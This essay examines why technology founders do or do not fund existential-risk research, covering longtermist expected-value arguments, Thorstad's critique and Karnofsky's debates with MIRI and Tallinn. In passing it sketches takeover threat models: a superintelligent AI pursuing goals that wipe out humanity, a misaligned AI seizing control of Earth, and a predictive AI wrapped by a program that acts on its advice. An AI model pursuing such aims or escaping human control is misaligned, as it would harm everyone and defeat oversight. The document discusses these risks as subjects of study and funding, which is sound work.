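Tallinn says that programming shaped how he judges arguments. At an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018, he said he looks for a "bug" in any argument he hears. If he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability, without necessarily believing it. Writing code full-time had taught him what it means to specify a thought completely, so he could ask whether a speaker was describing something a machine might understand or only combining metaphors.

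Recursive self-improvement was the idea that first persuaded Tallinn of the danger from AI. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. Tallinn read about the idea in blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI risk. He later came across other accounts of the danger, such as one in which AI systems outplan humans without ever understanding or improving themselves. He couldn't find a flaw in some of these either, so he divided his probability among them and became less certain about what would go wrong.

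Donors who judge a cause by checking each step of the argument for it should be less subject to the heuristics that favour visible recipients. A photograph of a hungry child changes how a donor feels, but not whether the argument is sound. It also doesn't matter whether the person making the argument is respectable. Tallinn's interviewer recalled that around 2010 Tallinn would talk to anyone with an interesting idea about AI, whatever their credentials.

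Tallinn also credits programming with teaching him humility. A programmer who is sure the code will work runs it and sees it fail, then fixes the mistake and often sees it fail again. But that lesson depends on running the code, and nobody can test an argument about superhuman AI that way. A programmer who reads through untested code and finds no fault has learned fairly little. Tallinn's method protects him better against visibly muddled arguments than against clear ones with a false premise.

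Some indirect evidence suggests that other founders also apply principles consistently. In a survey by Broockman and colleagues, 93% of founders said it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and 96% of founders asked about florists said it was fair for them to raise prices on holidays. Most Democrats and Republicans among the public thought the florists' price increases were unfair. The founders may simply like markets, or they may have relied on an argument while other people went by feeling.

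The habit can't be universal among the technology rich, many of whom never trained in a technical subject. Only 46 of the 100 people on Brockmann and colleagues' list had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and just nine had taken computer science as their main subject. (A degree isn't essential: Gates learned to program at school and left Harvard without one.)

Technical training can also make people more sceptical. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with people in effective altruism and AI risk research. One interviewee, a graduate student in computer science, said he had at first rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Programming is supposed to have persuaded Tallinn, but this student changed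 his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value lives that may or may not come to exist.

### Many failures for one success

A venture capitalist invests in dozens of young companies, expects most to fail, and relies on one or two to pay for the rest. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, argued that a philanthropist should work in much the same way, an approach he called hits-based giving.

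Suppose a funder can make ten grants that are each certain to do one unit of good, or ten that each have a one-in-ten chance of doing 30 units and otherwise do nothing. The safe grants do 10 units in total. The risky ones do 30 on average, but if they succeed or fail independently, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten fail. With 50 risky grants, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A large funder can therefore take risks that would probably result in a small donor achieving nothing.

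Most donors want to feel that their own gift made a difference. People used to venture investing need that feeling less, because they have often lost money on a single company without concluding that their strategy was wrong. Tallinn's early giving was similar to venture investing, in that he gave small sums to promising people who wanted to work on existential risk, then gave more to those who stayed and became productive. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects this way.

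Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists fund AI safety mainly because success would be so valuable, rather than because they have strong evidence that they can succeed. One of their interviewees, who gave mostly to malaria charities, called the expected values behind longtermist giving "magic numbers". In the example above, the choice between risky and safe grants depends on the estimates of a 10% chance of success and a benefit of 30 units. If the true chance is 1%, the ten risky grants do 3 units of good on average, and the funder should have chosen the safe ones.

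A venture investor eventually finds out whether an investment succeeded, because someone buys the company or it goes bankrupt, but a donor to existential-risk research gets no comparable evidence of whether a grant worked. The investor also can't lose more than the sum invested, whereas a badly chosen grant might make the danger worse.

Technology donors didn't invent this way of giving either. Karnofsky had worked at a hedge fund, and his best examples were the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill from a farm-machinery fortune. Both helped people alive at the time. Effective altruists now take similar risks for farm animals by funding research on meat grown from cells. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, named the Good Food Institute a top charity in 2016,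 although it thought such meat might take 10 to 70 years to become competitive. Experience with venture capital may make donors more tolerant of failure, but it doesn't determine whom they try to help.

### Seeing the technology up close

People who build or finance AI see its progress before the public does, which might make the danger feel less remote. Tallinn and Musk both invested early in DeepMind, and Kahn traces Tallinn's fear to that investment. In 2018, Tallinn himself gave more weight to reading Yudkowsky. He was already speaking at a conference on superhuman AI around 2010, the year DeepMind was founded, so his worry may have led him to invest.

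The other funders don't fit this idea well. Neither Moskovitz nor Buterin needed to work on AI to make his fortune. Zuckerberg's company has built AI systems for years, yet he and Chan give mainly to biomedical research and education. If closeness to AI were enough to make rich people fund AI safety, the field would have many more funders. Closeness to AI may still influence donors who already find the argument for AI safety plausible, by making the risk seem nearer.

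### Whose approval donors want

The Giving Pledge openly relies on donors wanting their peers' approval. Fortune (2011) reported that the financier Ted Forstmann credited Michael Bloomberg with persuading him to join, and that Steve Case, a co-founder of AOL, hoped the campaign would inspire others. Since members mostly write about education and health, a founder who wants their respect is likely to give to a university or a hospital.

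Effective altruists have their own conferences, shared houses and online forums, where supporting an unusual cause can raise a donor's standing. The movement's leaders turned towards existential risk sooner than many of its members, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that there was a disconnect over this between the leadership and the rest of the community. Billionaires are more likely to meet the leaders than the members, so they may hear more about extinction than ordinary effective altruists.

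Status explains the later donors' giving better than the first donors'. Tallinn said in 2018 that people could now discuss AI safety in public without being ostracized, which suggests that its early supporters risked their reputations. He deliberately lent his own reputation to them. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre with him, wrote in the New York Times that he had heard the arguments many times but took them seriously only when someone known for practical work in software took them seriously too.

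Some people also lose more than others by supporting an unfashionable cause. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he were a better person he might spend more time on AI safety, but he would then lose funding and have to support fewer students. Nobody can cut off a billionaire's funding in this way. Great wealth from any industry makes its owner less dependent on other people's opinions, and perhaps that independence matters more than where the money came from.

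### Gates, Scott and Musk on their own choices

Gates has most of the traits that supposedly lead a donor to fund work on existential risk. He is a programmer who built a technology company and likes to argue from numbers. In their 2010 Giving Pledge letter, he and Melinda Gates wrote about their good fortune and their parents' values, which explains why they give but not why they chose to fight disease. He gave that reason in a 2007 speech at Harvard. They had read that millions of children in poor countries were dying each year of diseases that rich countries had made harmless long ago. They had assumed the world would make it a priority to get medicines to those children, and were shocked to learn that it didn't, because markets didn't reward saving them and governments didn't pay for it.

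This is an argument from neglect, and funders of existential-risk research make the same argument for their own cause. Gates accepts at least some of their argument. On Reddit in 2015, he said he was concerned about superintelligence and didn't understand why some people were not, but he continued to spend most of his money on global health. In 2023 he told the BBC that going to Mars is expensive, while measles vaccine can save a life for about $1,000. He evidently wants to know what each dollar buys, which he can estimate for vaccines but not for research on superintelligence.

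Scott rejects the idea that a rich donor should work out the answer. In her 2019 Pledge letter she promised to keep giving "until the safe is empty". In a 2021 essay she wrote that it would be better if so much wealth were not in so few hands, and that other people are best placed to design and carry out solutions. Her gifts therefore come without restrictions. This principle is hard to apply to people in the 22nd century, who can't form an organisation or tell anyone what they need. Someone living now would have to decide for them, which is the kind of power Scott is trying to give up. She does not appear in Brockmann and colleagues' study, because Forbes left former wives off its list.

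Musk has given money to existential-risk research, including $10 million for work on AI risk in 2015. In a 2022 TED interview, he said that his companies are philanthropy too, if the word means love of humanity. He argued that Tesla speeds up the shift to sustainable energy and that SpaceX works for humanity's long-term survival by making it possible to live on more than one planet. Musk names future people as beneficiaries more plainly than most donors do, and he tries to help them mainly through companies he partly owns.

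A company can do more good than a charity. But when Musk's companies succeed, their shareholders grow richer, Musk most of all, so that success doesn't show what he would give up for future people. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that venture capitalists and technologists use existential risk to present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty, and so justify their own wealth and power. That may describe some people's motives, but it can't show that a particular project is useless.

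Tallinn disagrees with Musk's approach on engineering grounds. He said in 2018 that a system built to pursue two goals won't do very well at either, and that an organisation seeking both profit and the good of the world must therefore give up some of one to get more of the other, so he gave almost entirely to nonprofits.

### The few who fund existential risk

Technology fortunes could supply most of the money for existential-risk research even if few technology donors fund it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 400 rich technology donors fund such research, and 0.1% of 2,000 other rich donors do too. Four of the six funders then come from technology, but the other 396 technology donors do not fund it. The real pattern seems to be similar. A technology background may make this kind of giving several times more likely and still leave it very rare.

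Interviews with Tallinn or Moskovitz can't show how much a technology career raises the chance that a donor will fund this work, because both men already fund it. Each can explain how his career led to his cause, and may be right, but many founders with similar careers endowed universities instead. To measure the effect of a technology career, a researcher would have to compare the grants of technology donors with those of equally rich donors of the same age from finance or property. The surveys measure political opinions and the text studies measure words, so neither can replace that comparison.

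Success in business distorts the sample further. Founders who became billionaires have usually succeeded at something that was unlikely to work, which may make them more willing to back long shots. Founders whose companies failed might think differently, but they don't have fortunes to give away. Broockman and colleagues found that companies that had shut down were under-represented even in their survey.

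## How donors weigh future lives against present ones

A founder who wants to save as many lives as possible could spend $10 million on mosquito nets or on research into engineered pathogens. Donors and their advisers often compare such options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives, the same as a grant certain to save 10. The best-known argument for putting existential risk ahead of global health applies this calculation to the long-run future.

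### The argument step by step

Bostrom made the argument in a 2003 essay called *Astronomical Waste*. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, gave it a more careful form. It has four steps:

1. A life matters equally whenever the person lives.
2. A very large number of people may live in the future.
3. A gift made now can change the chance that they live.
4. So a gift that lowers the risk of extinction very slightly can do more good than one that helps many people today.

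Advisers make much the same case to technology donors. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs, wrote *The case for longtermism and safeguarding the future* for philanthropists. It starts from the common belief that a life is equally valuable wherever a person is born, and Founders Pledge argues that it is a short step to think the same about when a person is born.

Economists often count later benefits for less, partly because those benefits may never arrive. Greaves and MacAskill already account for that uncertainty by multiplying each benefit by its probability, but they can't accept pure time preference, which counts a benefit for less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 2% a year, one death today would matter as much as about 52 deaths 200 years from now. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the case for existential-risk work in *High risk, low reward*, but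 also notes that many philosophers find pure time preference hard to justify.

Estimates of the number of future people start from how long humanity might last. Humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it survived as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper supposes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the full billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion (10^14).

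Settling other planets would greatly increase the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 10^36 lives if people spread across the Milky Way, so even a 0.01% chance of that adds 10^32 to the expected total. Nearly all of the total therefore comes from the largest scenario that a donor doesn't rule out. Estimates also vary widely. According to *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable figure is at least 10^24. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney call 10^16 a typical lower-end estimate, 100 million times smaller. These figures support the claim that the future could be very large, but they don't measure how large it will be.

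Most gifts can't reliably affect people thousands of years from now, because later events undo or outweigh the effects. A donor who prevents extinction does affect them, because extinction can't be reversed and would leave no later generations.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants to maximise expected welfare should simply minimise existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions include how to spend money when any cause is open. The far future can begin as late as 100 years from now. They accept that malaria nets do a great deal of good, and use nets as a rough upper limit on what money can achieve in the near term.

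### A worked comparison

As an illustration, suppose a health charity saves one life for every $5,000, so $10 million saves 2,000 people. Research that cost the same would save 2,000 of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in four million (2,000 divided by 8.2 billion). This calculation doesn't count anyone unborn.

The threshold depends slightly on the cost of saving a life. Greaves and MacAskill use GiveWell's 2020 figure for malaria nets, about $4,000, which raises the threshold to three in ten million. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise it further, because malaria mostly kills young children, who lose more years than the average victim of extinction would. The calculation also depends on the catastrophe coming while most people alive today are still living.

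If a donor also counts 100 trillion future people, the research needs to lower the chance of extinction by only one in 50 billion to match the 2,000 lives. That threshold is about 12,000 times lower than it was without them. With 10^24 future people, it is one in 500 billion billion.

Whether real research passes either test depends on how much it lowers the risk. Suppose that a $10 billion programme would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point and that every $10 million contributed equally. Each $10 million would then save 82,000 living people in expectation, 41 times as many as the nets, and a donor could justify the research without considering future generations. If the whole programme lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, $10 million would save about 82 living people in expectation, far fewer than the nets would. But it would also allow a million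 future people to live, in expectation, so a longtermist would still choose the research.

How much a donor values future people affects the choice between the research and bed nets only if the research grant lowers the risk by between one in 50 billion and one in four million. A donor who thinks the effect is larger than that should fund the research even if future people count for nothing, and one who thinks it is smaller should buy nets even if future people count as much as present ones.

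### Whether creating people is a benefit

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so failing to create them doesn't wrong them. Extinction would still be terrible, because it would kill everyone alive and end the projects and traditions they care about. But the calculation would no longer count people not yet born, so the threshold in the example would go back up to one in four million.

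A donor with this view can still fund work on AI or pandemics if its benefits to living people justify the cost. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cost-effective enough to meet this standard.

Derek Parfit raised a well-known difficulty for person-affecting views. Suppose a country uses up its soil and water, so that life there is much worse in 200 years. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so everyone alive there after 200 years is someone who would not otherwise have existed. The policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that nothing is wrong with the policy, which most people reject. Someone who holds the view can reply that we owe decent conditions to whoever will exist, although we don't owe anyone existence. A donor who accepts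 that reply has a reason to protect the climate for later generations but still has no reason to count unborn people among the victims of extinction.

The question came up in January 2014 when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who advised large donors, met two advocates of work on AI risk. They were Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded it. The three published a transcript of their conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). Yudkowsky asked the others to imagine being a person in a future galaxy, and whether they would prefer never to have existed. He would not, and he found that persuasive. But his question assumes a person who exists and has preferences, and on a person-affecting view there is no such person when someone is never born.

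Yudkowsky claimed that saving a life is less than ten times as good as creating one, not that the two are equally good. The argument would still hold with a far larger discount. If a donor values creating a life at a thousandth of saving one, 100 trillion future people still count for as much as 100 billion living ones, twelve times the present population.

A donor can avoid the conclusion only by holding that extra people eventually stop adding much value. Karnofsky thought his own values might work like that. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, the dirt being present suffering. He very much wanted someone to remove the dirt, but he was much less sure how a larger canvas would improve the painting. He suggested that a happy civilisation of enormous size might be only three times as valuable as one of seven billion. On those numbers the future is worth 21 billion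 lives, and the threshold in the example is about one in ten million.

Yudkowsky asked whether a civilisation a tenth as large as ours would really lose much less than 90% of its value. Karnofsky said he wasn't sure. His view also oddly implies that the same happy life adds less to the world if a great many other people already exist, even if they live in another galaxy and never affect that life. Karnofsky said that billions of future generations were far outside the cases on which he had ever tested his morality, and he didn't offer his view as a worked-out theory.

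### If the danger never passes

The estimate of 100 trillion future people assumes some chance that humanity will survive for millions of centuries. Many funders of existential-risk research also think the danger is high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad shows that these two beliefs are hard to reconcile.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1−r, through the next as well with probability (1−r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, including this century, is

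v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself and v(1−r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

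fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut prevents more catastrophes, but humanity would probably not last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

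Suppose a century is worth ten billion lives and the risk of extinction stays constant at 20%. The $10 million grant in the example would then match the nets if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 25 million. That threshold is six times lower than it would be if only living people counted, whereas the estimate of 100 trillion lives made it 12,000 times lower. Thorstad's result therefore removes most of the advantage claimed for research, though it doesn't show that nets are the better purchase.

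More generous assumptions increase the gain less than one might expect. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% gains half of this century's value instead of a tenth. If all centuries are equally valuable but the donor could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every future century too, the gain would be five-ninths of a century's value. Both gains would be much larger if the risk were low to begin with.

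The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a species has learned to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to prevent it. If humanity survives that period and the risk then falls to a very low level, getting through this century opens the way to a very long future. Thorstad works out the value of the same cut, from 20% to 18%, for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk afterwards:

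| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries. That lowers the threshold for the $10 million grant to one in 40 billion, close to the figure based on 100 trillion future people. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century whatever happens later, because humanity would almost certainly not survive the remaining 49. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on staying alive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person should try to enjoy the time left.

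The argument works only if the period of danger is short and the safety that follows is nearly complete. Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting this and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail why it would or how wisdom would reduce the risk so much.

Musk's reason is that people will settle other planets. Doing so would protect them against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. A misaligned AI that had taken control of the Earth would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars.

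Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a rational society spends a growing share of its income on safety and drives the risk towards zero. But in the model the risk comes from consumption, whereas Ord and others mainly fear new technology. Some safety technology is also dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they probably won't, because each country would prefer others to pay.

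Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for instance by giving one authority the power to manage every other risk. This is a large omission for donors who fear AI most, because they may think superhuman AI will permanently settle humanity's prospects. But an authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be a permanent dictatorship, which would itself be a catastrophe.

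Cutting the risk now can be worth a lot even to a donor who doubts that the risk will fall later. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table and a 99% chance to a constant risk of 20%. The cut is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times what it would be worth if she ruled out the favourable case. But nearly all of that value depends on the 1% estimate, which is a guess about conditions hundreds of years from now.

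### Very small probabilities

Suppose a stranger asks for $5 and promises to save 10^50 lives by magic in return. If a listener thinks there is a one in 10^40 chance that he is telling the truth, paying him would save ten billion lives on average, so a listener who maximizes expected value should pay. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and he doesn't think the listener should pay. Greaves and MacAskill say their case for longtermism holds under changes to most of its assumptions, but concede that it may depend on how very small probabilities are treated.

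Karnofsky said that MIRI supporters had often ended arguments with him by saying "if there's even a chance". He objected especially to people who have no idea whether something will happen and so feel obliged to give it at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the payoff is large enough, that invented number becomes decisive. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a mistake and said he had tried to talk people out of it.

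He didn't think his own case relied on it, because he put the danger from AI at more than 50%. That answers only part of the objection, because even if the danger is very likely, the chance that a particular gift averts it may be tiny. A tiny chance can still justify acting. People sensibly wear seat belts, even though a belt is very unlikely to save anyone's life on a given trip. But records of many accidents show how much seat belts help, and donors have no such records for research on superhuman AI.

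If a donor ignores every probability below some limit, say one in a billion, her decision depends on how she divides up the same work. If a $10 billion programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, each $10 million grant within it lowers the chance by one in 100 million, which is above her limit. Each $10,000 gift lowers it by one in 100 billion, which is below. She would have to support the programme as a whole but dismiss every $10,000 gift that helps fund it.

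Yudkowsky made a related point with an imaginary lottery ticket. The ticket pays its holder $1 but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. Each ticket costs others $10 on average, yet people who ignore small chances would buy one. Karnofsky replied that he treats well-founded probabilities differently from guesses. He would take the ticket's odds seriously because they are known, but he wouldn't let a speculative estimate outweigh a view of the world he finds equally plausible just because the estimate involves a bigger number.

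Karnofsky described how he weighed conflicting views. One colleague at GiveWell thought that donors couldn't affect the far future and should relieve suffering now. Under expected value, the possibility that a grant helps an astronomical number of future people would outweigh the colleague's view almost completely. Karnofsky instead gave the two views closer to equal weight, which leads naturally to splitting a budget between them. Yudkowsky warned that anyone who departs from the standard axioms of rational choice will run into a problem somewhere. He also thought the approach could justify too much, because a donor who prefers certainty to scale could use it to reject GiveWell's charities and help whoever happened to be standing in front of her. Karnofsky thought it was more dangerous to always maximize expected value, since someone who does so can more easily justify stealing money to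 give to charity.

### How Karnofsky advised donors

Karnofsky's conclusions mattered because he was advising Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) accepted that most of the good that people can do may go to later generations. This belief made him more interested in scientific research and global catastrophic risks. Without it, he wrote, he would probably have favoured aid to the world's poor and taken much more interest in animal welfare. But he gave only limited weight to *Astronomical Waste*, because it relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future.

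He also argued that caring about the future does not determine where a donor should give. The developers of the steam engine changed the lives of many later generations without planning to, and he knew of few people who had achieved as much by trying to foresee the far future. Donors also learn more from projects with visible results. Since Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, almost anything that makes people richer and more capable might reduce that risk.

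The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Few people before the 20th century tried to improve the distant future, so they would have had few successes even if their methods were good. Earlier generations also had no nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, so history contains almost no examples of the problem that existential-risk funders want to solve.

In an email exchange that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) edited for publication, Yudkowsky objected that it was wildly unreasonable to suppose that the charity that saves the most lives per dollar today would also be the best one for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill also think this is unlikely. Karnofsky replied that his claim was instead that someone who understands malaria charities but not existential risk should give to malaria charities until that changes. He said that if a good dentist who knew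 nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week doing whatever would help Africa most, he would tell the dentist to spend the week working as a dentist.

Karnofsky was also wary of MIRI's case because, like a get-rich-quick scheme, it promised altruists incredible results and benefited the people making it. A reader might be right to hold back even without finding a flaw, especially since the technical experts Karnofsky consulted thought MIRI's arguments were wrong. Tallinn does nearly the opposite when he can't find a flaw in an argument.

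Yudkowsky answered by describing a mistake he had made. In 2009 he doubted that economists understood the economy well enough for the US government's response to the financial crisis to do any good. By 2014 he believed that if officials had shared his doubts and given up, the country would have fallen into another Great Depression. He thought that despair about existential risk might be the same mistake. Karnofsky replied that the right action depends on what the person taking it knows. He thought the Federal Reserve was right to use its expertise in 2009, but that if someone had put Yudkowsky in charge of it, Yudkowsky should have handed it straight back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

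The two men agreed about marginal value, which *Astronomical Waste* doesn't discuss. Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, and it usually falls as a cause receives more money. Even the most important cause can have all the money it can use well. Yudkowsky accepted that after enough spending on existential risk, the next dollar should go somewhere else, perhaps to malaria nets. He reread the essay and found nothing false in it, but he could see why readers might wish Bostrom had added that charities devoted to existential risk aren't necessarily the best way to reduce it.

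In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky guessed that if Africa hadn't had so many health problems, Bill Gates might have been working on catastrophic risks instead. He saw this as one reason to think that solving today's problems also helps with later ones. Yudkowsky thought it exceedingly unlikely that Gates would have taken up work like MIRI's.

Karnofsky's example of the dentist fits most donors better than it fits a billionaire. He was describing someone with a few thousand dollars to give and perhaps two hours a year to decide where to send it, not a foundation with a research staff. Karnofsky recognised the difference, and wrote that he expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like the Against Malaria Foundation, although he didn't yet know what it was. He later changed his mind about AI. In the January conversation, Yudkowsky had asked Karnofsky how much money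 he would need to control before he tried to fund work on dangers such as bioterrorism and AI. Karnofsky said less than Good Ventures already had.

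## Why research on technical risks is hard for donors to support

By the time of that conversation, Karnofsky had known about MIRI for about seven years. He first heard of it in 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell and MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. GiveWell looked for charities whose programmes were proven, cost-effective and able to grow. The institute had no such programmes, but its supporters kept raising it. GiveWell (2010) told its blog readers that the risks and possible benefits of AI were enormous, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but it still didn't think the institute was a good place for their money. Karnofsky published many of his later exchanges with the institute and its supporters, so other donors can follow how he reached his judgment and then changed much of it.

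The institute argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might appear within 20 to 100 years. The machine would pursue whatever goal its programmers gave it, and people could not stop it. Most possible goals leave no room for what humans value, so unless the machine was designed very carefully, it would probably wipe out humanity. The institute wanted to work out in advance how to build a machine with a goal that people could live with, and it called such a machine Friendly AI.

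### Few organisations can use more money

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute and published his notes. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Some of its staff worked on theory, such as how a program could keep rewriting its own code without losing its original goal. Others tried to publish in academic journals, ran a residential programme for visiting fellows, or planned a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects like nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books.

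Karnofsky asked whether the institute could do substantially more with substantially more money. Its staff said they had no immediate plans for it. They said a project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they first needed the theory and the right team.

A malaria charity can buy roughly twice as many nets with twice as much money, but a research group with only a handful of suitable people must find or train more before it can double its output. Donors rarely offer to fund jobs that nobody is qualified to do, and without those jobs, few people prepare for a career in the field. In 2011, a donor who believed that AI was the most important problem in the world could therefore have found very little to fund.

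### Donors borrow other people's judgment

Karnofsky suspected that the institute's research wouldn't help, but he told its staff that his intuitions didn't matter much because he knew so little about AI. He looked instead to people who should know more about it. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally mostly shared his doubts.

The staff replied that Thiel and Tallinn both supported them. Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal and hadn't found one. Karnofsky had already taken Thiel into account, but said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

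A donor who relies on endorsements still has to judge the endorsers. Thiel was an investor and Tallinn was a programmer, and neither did research on AI. Endorsements may also depend on one another. Huw Price began to take the arguments seriously because Tallinn did, so a donor who counted both endorsements would partly have counted the same judgment twice.

Karnofsky suggested another way for the institute to prove itself. If its staff had rare insight into intelligence, they should be able to produce patents, papers, or products in harmless areas such as speech recognition. The staff agreed about papers and were trying to publish some. They were less sure about patents and products, because generally useful knowledge about advanced AI could help someone build a dangerous AI before anyone built a Friendly one. Karnofsky doubted that this risk outweighed the benefits.

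The institute became harder to assess because it had a reason to withhold the results that would best have shown its ability. Outsiders cannot distinguish a group that keeps dangerous discoveries to itself from one that has discovered nothing.

### Tallinn defends early research

On 10 May 2011, Karnofsky telephoned Tallinn and asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools that were likely to make AI safer (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, a transcript they edited together). Tallinn said that he had limited knowledge of its research, and that its most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem, since many AI developers he had met were unaware of it. He wanted the institute to build tools as well, such as hidden tripwires that would shut down an AI system if it behaved unexpectedly. He also thought it had enough money for what it was already doing.

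If Tallinn was right, the institute had already achieved something valuable, but that alone isn't a reason to give it more. Later donations could only spread the warning further or pay for tools it might not be able to build.

Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He expected that by the time the problem became urgent, researchers would have much better tools, including more capable AI, and that these would make the earlier theory obsolete. Tallinn thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that people would die in an AI disaster. He felt like someone with a terminal disease who would rather try an uncertain treatment than do nothing.

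Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. When Tallinn compared their efforts to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they imagined, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought there was a bomb, but that nobody present knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He said people in that position should work on other important problems.

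Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Tallinn thought the stakes were so high that anyone who called the work useless should have to prove it, while Karnofsky thought the institute should have to show that its work was relevant. Since neither side had much evidence, where they placed the burden of proof nearly decided the matter.

In the emails, Karnofsky described a very powerful AI that wouldn't need the institute's theory. It would predict the results of a possible action and print the prediction. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable, because someone could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and carried that step out. Karnofsky thought people were unlikely to do this unless it was clearly safe.

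Tallinn then listed what had to be true for this scenario to make the institute's work worthless. The first superhuman AI would have to be of this kind, it would have to make its predictions without side effects, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous AI. Three independent conditions that each have an even chance will all be true only one time in eight. Tallinn put the scenario below 10% from the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position. He thought it most likely that people using specialised AI tools would overtake the institute's work before superhuman AI arrived, and he saw another strong possibility that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years.

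Tallinn gave superhuman AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and Karnofsky found that reasonable. Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed much more about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use AI than about computer science. A donor therefore could not have settled the question by hiring a computer scientist.

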